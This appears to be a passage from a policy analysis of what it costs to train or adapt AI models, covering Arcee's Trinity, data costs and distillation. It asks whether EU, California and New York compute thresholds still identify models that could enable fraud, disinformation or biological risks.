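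A rough calculation shows why the numbers are so low. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the posts in the disinformation campaign average 75 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model writes them, the total is

65,000 × 75 × 2 × (7 × 10^9) ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about three minutes. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, but the job would still take well under a day.

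Puri also estimated the computation needed for five legitimate uses, to see whether a limit on computing power could stop these campaigns without stopping ordinary work. He estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and that training a system to recommend adverts takes 10^18 to 10^19. A limit low enough to prevent the disinformation campaign would therefore also block routine biology research, which is enough for his main argument. However, his claim that all five uses take more computation than any of the campaigns doesn't match his own figures. He puts a day of transcription at a 20-person call centre at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP, far less than the disinformation posts would take.

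Puri's weakest assumption is that models under 30 billion parameters can deceive people well enough. He simulated the computing load but not the victims' responses, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully proved these models can do it. He expects any that fall short to be good enough soon, because the model size needed for a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. His sources date from no later than May 2025, so that year was probably 2024 to 2025.

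Making a model ten times smaller also doesn't cut its training compute tenfold, because developers now train small models on far more text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A model a tenth of the size trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^23, only a quarter less. The smaller model does need much less compute to run, which is what matters to a criminal who downloads it.

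The campaigns also depended on things that no model provides, however good its training data. In the email fraud simulation, Puri assumed that the attacker had already broken into the company's email accounts. The disinformation campaign needed 13,000 social media accounts.

### How persuasive are small models?

The evidence on persuasion supports Puri's assumption fairly well. He cites Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who tested political messages from language models of different sizes. Models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human comparison group and did as well as many larger models. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns.

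Model size therefore seems to matter little once a model can write clear, relevant text. A small developer can already afford to train a 7-billion-parameter model, so it wouldn't need better data to get this ability. But the experiment tested only single messages. A fraudster trying to keep a suspicious victim talking for several weeks may get more from a larger model that can stay consistent and adapt to what the victim says.

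Fake images and audio take even less compute. In one experiment that Puri cites, people could identify fake images of faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The image model had under a billion parameters. People did about as well with synthetic speech, some of it from a model with fewer than 10 million parameters. A hobbyist could afford to train either kind of model.

Puri's evidence on targeted phishing is weaker evidence about small open models, because the researchers tested Claude 3.5, a large closed model. It wrote phishing emails that worked as well as those by human experts, and in a separate experiment it changed people's beliefs and behaviour more effectively than humans who were paid to persuade. Puri argues that smaller open models should manage the same, since several with fewer than 32 billion parameters have overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena,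 a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Those rankings are weak support for the claim, because users might prefer a model for its friendly tone or neat formatting, which doesn't show how many people would click on the links in its phishing emails.

Crime figures don't show how much small models contribute to fraud. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023, and a quarter of US adults in a McAfee survey had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. But victims and investigators rarely know which model a criminal used, and email fraud was common long before language models could write convincing emails.

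One documented case is DeepNude, which originally used a small image model that ran on ordinary hardware. People downloaded the app more than 95,000 times in its first week. Copies appeared on other sites soon after the original code went offline, and extortionists still use them.

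## What must a small developer still pay for?

Arcee AI, an American start-up, spent about $20 million on a project whose final training run would cost under $3 million by the usual formula. Practice runs, failed starts, data and salaries account for much of the difference. Better training data lowers only some of these costs, and producing it adds others. Someone who wants to cause harm can avoid nearly all of them by downloading a model that a company has already released. Better data therefore helps such a person mainly by improving the released models.

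### Three ways to get a capable model

A developer can train a model from scratch, continue training a released base model, or use a released model as it is. In the table, the figures for training from scratch come from Arcee's project. The figures for continued training range from a small fine-tuning job to the heavy post-training Arcee did on its own base model. The staff and time figures in the last two columns are rough estimates.

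| | Train from nothing | Continue training a released model | Use a released model as it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | About 10^24 FLOP | 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, plus any reinforcement learning | None |
| Data | 17 trillion tokens | Thousands of examples to 230 billion tokens | None |
| Staff | 13 full-time, plus outside suppliers | One to ten, with some experience | One |
| Time | Six months | Days to months | Hours |
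| Cost | $20 million | A few thousand dollars to several million | Under $1 per million tokens |
| Ability reached | Behind the best released models on science and programming | The released model's abilities, plus more skill in a chosen area | That of the best released models, usually some months behind the frontier |

Continued training can be very cheap. DeepSeek fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter R1 student for a few thousand dollars of chip time. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, says 64 H100s were enough for the company's earlier business of adapting other companies' models. Those chips would rent for about $136,000 a month at November 2026 prices. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says businesses that start from a capable open model need only a fraction of the resources used at the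 frontier. Foody has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs Mercor, which sells data for this kind of work, but the chip costs support it.

The cost rises when a developer wants broad improvement. Arcee fine-tuned its largest model on a dataset of 230 billion tokens, and one pass through it takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Reinforcement learning then used about a thousand of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Renting that many chips for a month would cost over $2.1 million even at the H100's lower price, which is as much as a small developer's whole pretraining run.

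With enough compute, continued training can improve an existing model substantially. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI improved its models for 18 months through post-training alone, using GPT-4o as the base throughout. Continued training on specialist text seems to add less. DatologyAI's *Data quality is the compute multiplier* reports that Thomson Reuters trained an existing model on 100 billion more tokens from a legal collection, for under 1% of the original pretraining budget, and the model gained 5% on a legal benchmark. DatologyAI sells data curation, so the true gain may well be smaller.

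### How Arcee trained a model for $20 million

Arcee turned to pretraining in July 2025 because many of its American customers didn't want Chinese models, and the best open models increasingly came from China. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe the result. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its pretraining compute was

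6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third above a small developer's limit. It would take 930,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak and cost $2.7 million.

The real run took longer. According to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, it used 2,048 B300s for 33 days, or 1.6 million chip-hours. A B300 is much faster than an H100, so Arcee got far less from its chips than the formula assumes. The hardware was so new that the engineers had to try different versions of their software to find one that worked well on it, and the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. At the H100's price, 1.6 million hours would cost $4.8 million, and B300s rent for more.

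The first ten days also went badly. Most layers of Trinity contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to four of them. After about a trillion tokens, the router was sending too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, and the model stopped improving. Several fixes each helped for a while. The team was short of time, so it made six changes at once, and the next run worked. Sirovatka and colleagues don't know which changes mattered.

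Arcee had already rehearsed by training two smaller models with the same basic design. The training used up to 512 H200 chips, for just over 30 days on one model and about 45 days on the other, or at most 920,000 chip-hours in total. The problem with the router appeared only in the larger model.

The $20 million covered compute, salaries, data and storage for four models over six months, according to the Arcee announcement that Interconnects quotes. VentureBeat wrongly attributes the whole sum to the 33-day training run, although the money also paid for learning how to do one. The total may have been higher than $20 million. Arcee had raised just under $50 million, and its chief executive says it committed 65–70% of its capital to these models, which would be over $30 million.

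Arcee also relied on people at other companies. Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the model every day. The technical report also credits 30 people at DatologyAI, which supplied the data, and seven at Prime Intellect, which managed the chips. Some of the outside staff probably worked on the project only part-time, but without them Arcee would have needed more staff or more time.

Arcee released a finished reasoning version later in 2026. The table compares its scores from the model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the highest scores among three Chinese models (GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi K2.5).

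| Test | Trinity | Best of three Chinese models | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Airline customer service, with tools | 88.0 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 83.4 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76.3 | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.2 | 75.4 | 75.6 |

Trinity did as well as models from much better-funded companies on mathematics and simulated customer service, but it scored lowest of all five models on science and programming. Most of its mathematical ability came from post-training. An earlier version, built on the same base model with only light post-training, scored 24.4 on AIME 2025 and 63.3 on GPQA.

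Trinity also answers far more obscure factual questions correctly than Phi-4, the Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic text. The earlier version of Trinity scored 23.9 on SimpleQA, compared with Phi-4's 3.0, although Phi-4 used almost two-thirds as much training compute. This is probably partly because Trinity has nearly thirty times as many parameters in which to store facts. It uses only a few of them for each token, so the extra parameters add almost nothing to its training compute.

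It is unclear how much of this came from good data. Trinity's base model has roughly 2.5 times fewer active parameters than Zhipu's GLM-4.5 base model and scored about as well, but the two also differ in design and training method. Arcee didn't report training the same model on ordinary text, which would have isolated the effect of the data.

### What does the data cost?

Most pretraining text costs a developer nothing, although writing it took enormous work. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to $2.14 per thousand words. Even at that rate, writing the data would typically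 cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

At that rate, the roughly nine trillion tokens of Trinity's data that were not generated by a model would cost about $14 billion (assuming three-quarters of a word per token). Good writing costs far more than this method estimates. The method gives a value of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whereas the fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce. But no developer would pay people to write trillions of words of web text, much of it repetitive, so the estimate is more useful as a measure of how heavily developers depend on free text and how quickly costs would rise for a subject with little of it.

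Developers still pay for examples of skilled work, which people rarely post online. In China, a record of someone using a piece of software sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task sells for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500), according to 硅星人's article on data suppliers, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million, about as much as the chips for a 10^24 FLOP training run.

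These prices explain the appeal of distillation. At 1,000 yuan each, buying as many records as DeepSeek used examples to train R1's student models would cost about $118 million, while DeepSeek generated its examples with about $15,000 of chip time. Generated examples can't fully replace records of people at work, because those records can show a model how to do tasks that no teacher model does well.

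Buyers also have to check the data they buy. 硅星人 reports that model companies have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be messy. Even well-known material can be poor. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after a check of 138 of its programming tasks found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

The largest developers spend heavily on data of this kind. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates of over $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies. Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*,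 or about $83 million each on average.

Practice environments for long tasks are another large expense. Epoch AI cites a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. A small developer couldn't buy nearly as wide a range of tasks, but it might be able to afford a few hundred good examples from one field.

Filtering public text costs much less. Scoring and filtering 15 trillion tokens to make FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection of web pages, took about 6,000 H100-hours, or $18,000 at November 2026 prices. The whole project, including experiments, took about 80,000 H100-hours, or $236,000. These figures come from *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), which calculates that the filtered text let a model reach the same performance with about an eighth of the tokens.

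Having a model write the data takes far more compute. DatologyAI generated over eight trillion tokens for Trinity, mostly by rewriting web pages. This took more than a million H100-hours, which exceeds the 930,000 that the formula gives for training Trinity.

*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* argues that this is a good use of compute. If better data has a compute multiplier of m, a developer can spend up to this share of its compute on data work without ending up worse off:

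α_max = 1 − 1/m

For a multiplier of 6, the limit is 83%, and the article recommends 80%. But a developer who uses close to the limit gains very little. If a share α of the budget goes to data, training with the rest achieves (1 − α) × m times what the whole budget would have achieved with ordinary text, where m is the multiplier. At 80% and a multiplier of 6, that is only 1.2 times. If FineWeb-Edu's eightfold saving held at 10^24 FLOP, a developer with 700,000 H100-hours could use 80,000 of them on the same work and still achieve about seven times as much as with ordinary text. Developers who can download FineWeb-Edu don't need to use even those 80,000 hours.

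### What the price of the final run leaves out

Companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, rather than on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared total research spending at MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They used financial documents that MiniMax and Zhipu published when they went public, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

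| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other research compute for each $1 of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

At these ratios, a small developer's $2.1 million run would require $9 million to $22 million of research compute in total. That estimate is probably too high for a developer who copies a published method. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can see what has worked for others. MiniMax seems to fit that pattern, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models. Zhipu doesn't fit it. Epoch AI takes the two companies' spending as a sign that copying frontier ideas doesn't remove the need for experiments.

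Arcee's experience suggests that copying others' work removes some of these costs. The team spent about two months studying published research before settling on a design. It chose its training algorithm, Muon, partly because Moonshot had used it for Kimi, although nobody had compared it with the usual alternative at that scale. But Arcee couldn't learn from published results how its own unusually sparse model would behave on new chips, and it lost time on that.

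Skilled staff are the next largest cost that can be separated out. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half of the year. A smaller team of thirteen people, each earning $350,000 a year (about what a junior researcher makes at OpenAI or Anthropic), would cost $2.3 million for six months, slightly more than the chips for a 10^24 FLOP run.

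Using the model also costs money, especially if it works as an agent on long tasks. CloudPrice's *Arcee Trinity Large Thinking* lists prices from $0.25 per million tokens the model reads and $0.80 per million it writes. At those prices, a task using 100 million tokens would cost $25 to $80, about as much as the simulated cyberattacks on open models. A thousand attempts would cost $25,000 to $80,000.

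People who don't want a hosting company to see their requests have to run the model themselves. Arcee tested Trinity on a server with eight H200s. Even at the H100's price, eight chips cost about $17,000 a month. Running costs are probably falling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same hardware now supports nearly twice as much agent work.

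### Why downloading beats training

Someone seeking to cause harm who trained a model from scratch would usually pay millions of dollars for one worse than the free models. Arcee had experienced engineers, a specialist data supplier and $20 million, and its model still trailed Chinese open models on science and programming. It is cheaper to wait for others to release a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier ability will become widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

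Arcee pretrained its own models for commercial reasons. It wanted to sell to companies that distrusted Chinese models, and it didn't want to depend on other developers' releases. Neither reason matters much to a criminal. Pretraining is also much harder to hide than downloading a model, because the developer has to rent thousands of chips for weeks and deal with suppliers and staff who might ask what the model is for.

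A released model may lack the ability someone wants, perhaps because its developer removed the relevant text from the training data. Training a new model from scratch is still a poor solution, because any text that could teach it the ability could also be used to continue training the released model. If the text isn't available, neither model can learn from it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models don't catch up easily with further training, but a second or even a hundredth attempt costs far less than pretraining.

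Biological sequence models are the main exception, and a small developer can already afford to train most of them. A general language model can't replace these models, so a small group with an unusual dataset could have good reason to train its own from scratch. Training from scratch would also make more sense if companies stopped releasing strong models, although nobody could withdraw the ones already released.

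For language models, the data choices that matter most are those of companies that release weights. DatologyAI's synthetic text took more than a million GPU-hours to produce, and everyone who downloads Trinity benefits from it for free. They can also use any dangerous knowledge the model learned from its training data. Arcee also released a version of Trinity from partway through pretraining, before it added any instruction data. A developer can't rely on later safety training to protect a release like that, so choosing the pretraining data is one of the few safeguards left.

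### Will these costs disappear?

Much of what Arcee paid for could soon be free. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* points out that datasets stay useful longer than models, so a good one from 2024 can still train models in 2026. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Arcee's leaders, says another team could download the best open dataset, although he doubts it would work quite as well, because open datasets still have too few tokens. Olmo's training code is also public. AI research assistants could take over some of the debugging and monitoring that Arcee's thirteen staff did.

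If all this became free, the cost of a similar model would fall towards the price of the chips. Repeating Olmo 3's development would cost about $4.1 million, roughly a fifth of what Arcee spent. A group that could never have assembled a team and suppliers like Arcee's might manage that.

Even with public recipes and research assistants, a small developer still has to pay for chips. An assistant can suggest a better experiment or spot a failing run sooner, but testing its ideas takes computing power, and so does running the assistant. Heavy reinforcement learning also remains expensive because the model has to make many attempts at each task.

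A small developer still has to obtain any private data it needs. Companies that pay $1,500 for a record of someone's work have little reason to give it away, and the most dangerous biological measurements may never be published. An attacker would also still need other things, such as network access or a laboratory.

Companies that release models would save money as well. If start-ups could build something like Trinity for $4 million, more of them would probably do so, and some would release their models. Training from scratch would become cheaper, but the free models would also improve.

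## Do compute thresholds still pick out the right models?

Compute thresholds still work fairly well for identifying the general-purpose models in which new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first. They are poor at tracking an ability as it spreads to cheaper models, and they miss specialised biological models almost completely. A small developer who uses 10^24 FLOP is at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones, and none of these thresholds counts the compute used to train a teacher model. Thresholds low enough to cover that developer would also cover universities and start-ups, and would still miss someone who adapts a downloaded model for a few dollars.

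### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

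A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, for example by submitting weak benchmark results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts toward the 10^25 threshold. They aren't binding but will guide enforcement. The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning, the training behind any existing weights the developer started from, and the generation of synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute used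 for public synthetic data, failed experiments, safety tests, training reward models (which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning) and training a teacher model for distillation.

Under a separate rule, people who modify somebody else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today.

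California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers of these models must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

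New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 removed that clause (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and the definitions no longer mention distillation, teacher models or generated data (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

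| Rule | Line | Compute it counts | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Training, inherited weights, unpublished synthetic data | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Training and later modifications | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Training and later modifications | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Pretraining and post-training | Revoked |

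The revoked order required companies to tell the US government about training runs above its compute threshold, how they secured the models, and the results of their safety tests. The White House has since called for overriding state rules on AI development in its National Policy Framework for AI, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so both state thresholds could disappear.

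In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal is aimed at frontier companies, so it would affect small developers mainly by changing which models those companies train and release. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposal's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

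### Counting one distilled student

The compute attributed to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student, which was built on an Alibaba base model, depends heavily on what a law counts. The table adds up the compute one item at a time, first for the real student and then for a hypothetical one whose teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the figure assumed earlier for a frontier run. Generating the training examples took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The hypothetical case uses the same figure, although a larger teacher would need more compute to generate them.

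| Running total (FLOP) | Teacher: R1 | Teacher: frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning the student | 2.5 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Plus generating the examples | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Plus training the teacher | 4 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Plus pretraining the base model | 7.5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |

The real student model stays below 10^25 FLOP even when all the compute behind it is counted, including the teacher model's. The hypothetical student exceeds both the European and American thresholds, but only if the teacher's compute is counted, and no current rule counts it.

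Under the EU guidelines, the real student's total is the compute used for the base model, the fine-tuning and any unpublished examples, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. New York's definition of a frontier developer is based on the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Alibaba's pretraining therefore wouldn't count against DeepSeek, and the total would be at most 10^22 FLOP. Cooley describes New York's definition of a frontier model as tracking California's, so the result in California should be the same.

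Starting from a bigger base model would raise the student model's compute total under the European rules but would not change its developer's duties. If the base model had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the student would exceed the threshold from the start. The company that trained the base model would have to comply, but a developer who modified it would take on duties only after using more than 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A small developer could use an entire 10^24 FLOP budget to modify any model trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP and not become its provider.

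Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data matters only for developers close to the threshold. Generating Phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. At that ratio, the rule pushes a model over the threshold only if its own training took between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A company in that range could get back under the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, because public data doesn't count. The Commission exempts published synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But the exemption rewards a company for giving other developers the data that reduced its own compute needs.

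New York's deleted clause wouldn't have covered a small developer either. At November 2026 prices, $5 million rents enough H100 time for about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice a small developer's limit. The clause also wouldn't have applied to models distilled from R1, because R1 was too small. The original law placed its main duties on developers who had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models, so the clause would mostly have affected large companies distilling their own models, and perhaps well-funded rivals copying those models.

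### The case for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold to decide which models regulators should look at, and then using tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. They don't claim that compute measures danger precisely. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and any precautions can be lifted if they prove unnecessary.

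Compute is a useful threshold because developers have to plan for it before training, whereas they can't test a model until it exists. A company that has reserved 7 million H100-hours knows it is about to cross 10^25 FLOP and can improve its security before there is a model to steal. A cloud provider can check roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the code or data. A compute threshold also excludes most small organisations, because a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $21 million in chip rental and a 10^26 FLOP run about $210 million.

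Heim and Koessler add that evading a compute threshold is largely self-defeating, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it ends up with a weaker model. They treat efficiency gains as gradual progress across the whole field rather than as a way to evade the threshold. Distillation weakens this argument for narrow skills, where it saves a great deal of compute, but weakens it much less for broad abilities.

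For abilities that depend on general skill, the evidence so far supports a high compute threshold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the models behind the big jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, came from companies with enormous compute. The Epoch AI essay on compute metrics, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, lists many faults in those metrics but still predicts that new frontier abilities will keep appearing at the companies that use the most compute.

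The height of the threshold matters, though. Epoch AI's speculative guess is that o1, the first reasoning model, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is above the European threshold but below the 10^26 that California and New York later chose. If the guess is right, the higher threshold would have missed the model that introduced one of the largest recent advances.

### Where the filter fails

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that her paper overlooks the limited purpose of thresholds. Their reply is reasonable if a threshold is only a first filter, but even a first filter doesn't help if the models that need attention fall below the threshold.

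Post-training is one reason compute thresholds might no longer pick out the right models. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI then added reasoning training that probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%. Part of that gain came from letting the model think for longer before answering. Thresholds count both kinds of training compute equally, although reasoning training raised these scores far more per unit of compute. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining, because fine-tuning used little compute and was hard to track. That advice is now outdated, and the European and state rules are right to count both.

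This problem may partly resolve on its own. Epoch AI says compute for reasoning training is growing about tenfold every three to five months, fast enough that it could soon make up most of the total. A company that relies on heavy reinforcement learning would then cross a threshold because of that compute. Thresholds would still miss models improved by small amounts of very effective post-training.

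Software and tools cause a different problem, because they can make a model more capable after training, and no way of counting training compute can capture that gain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, on the same training compute. Models in the hacking tests also did better when ordinary scanning software pointed them to the right function.

Neither objection does much to weaken the claim that thresholds catch abilities when they first appear, since o1 and o3 both came from a company that thresholds were meant to find. The objections matter more for how abilities spread later. R1 came close to o1's abilities within months, using less than half the compute that triggers the European rule, and DeepSeek published its weights. A compute threshold would therefore have caught the ability when only one company had it, but missed it once anyone could download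 it.

European law deliberately targets models at the current frontier. The European Commission states that "high-impact capabilities" doesn't refer to a fixed level, so a model that reaches the 2026 frontier in 2028 will probably not qualify, however dangerous the 2026 frontier was. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

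Biology is the main case where a compute threshold can miss even the first appearance of a dangerous capability. The DNA model Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 both fall below every current threshold. They would probably be exempt at any size, because the European guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as modelling physical systems, and the New York law covers only models trained on broad data for general use. The revoked US order would have covered both, since Evo 2 exceeded its threshold for biological models by a factor of 22 and ESM3 by a factor of 11.

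Data filtering creates a similar problem for language models, because a compute threshold would cover a frontier model trained on filtered data but miss a smaller model trained on unfiltered data.

### Should the line move down or up?

A compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If the compute required falls threefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP must drop to 10^24 after about two years and to 10^23 after about four. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the threshold must reach those levels after one and two years.

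A threshold of 10^24 would cover open research models such as Olmo 3, as well as Arcee's Trinity. A threshold of 10^23 would cover ordinary models with a billion parameters, because the Commission chose that figure as typical for models of that size. The developers of all these models would have to assess serious risks and report to a regulator, which would have to read the reports. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers began. Limits on running models face the same difficulty, as Puri's comparison of fraud with legitimate computing showed.

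Falling thresholds also do little about adapting existing models, which is the cheapest route for someone who wants to cause harm. SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill, had a second threshold for developers who further trained a model that was already covered. To catch the kind of fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used to restore biological knowledge, such a threshold would have to be near 10^19 FLOP. That much compute takes about eight hours on one H100 and costs $25, so the threshold would also cover an enormous number of students and hobbyists.

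Erben and colleagues instead recommend using the compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of ability becomes harder as methods improve. The threshold then has to rise as frontier training runs grow, or it will pick out more than the top 10 or 20. Heim and Koessler give two more reasons to raise it: experience may show that models just above it are harmless, and cheaper compute brings ever smaller organisations within its scope.

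No single compute threshold can cover both new abilities and older ones that have spread to smaller models. If regulators raise the threshold as frontier compute grows, it will still cover models with new abilities but miss the smaller ones. If they lower it as training becomes more efficient, it will cover more harmless models than they can handle. The European Commission has the power to change the EU threshold, and it would do better to raise it in step with the frontier and use other tools for abilities that have spread.

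A low compute threshold makes more sense when it applies to one kind of model. Restoring the 10^23-operation threshold for biological sequence models would cover ESM3 and Evo 2 but not ordinary chatbots. It would still burden academic groups working on vaccines and treatments, and it would miss smaller models trained on unusually dangerous data. Requiring a short notification, with testing only where the training data gives cause for concern, would limit this burden.

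### Counting more of the compute

A developer can lower its official compute total by shifting work to activities that don't legally count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on building a model, including teacher models, synthetic data, discarded versions and failed branches. The proposal would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the accounting gives developers no reason to skip safety tests. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to justify them in an itemised report that regulators could audit.

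They would also exempt models and data that the developer got free from somebody else, because anyone can already use these and their cost is often impossible to find out. To stop a company releasing a half-finished model just to reset its count, regulators could still include anything it had released in the previous six months or so.

This would make the R1 student's total depend on who trained it. DeepSeek trained the teacher itself, so it would have to count R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but not the compute used to train Alibaba's free base model. An outsider who did the same fine-tuning after R1's release could leave out both and report about 10^22 FLOP. Someone who bought answers from a closed model would count the small amount of compute used to generate them, but apparently not the compute used to train the model.

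Fuller accounting would therefore catch large companies that hide compute in a teacher model or a dataset. It would do little about small developers who build on open models, and it might even catch the wrong small developers. Among the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, total research compute was roughly 4 to 10 times the compute used in the final runs. If a start-up with a final run of 10^24 FLOP had to count experiments at that ratio, it would report between 4 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the top of that range reaches the European threshold. Casper and colleagues would count less than this, because some research serves no particular model, but a broader definition can still effectively lower a threshold even if the number stays the same.

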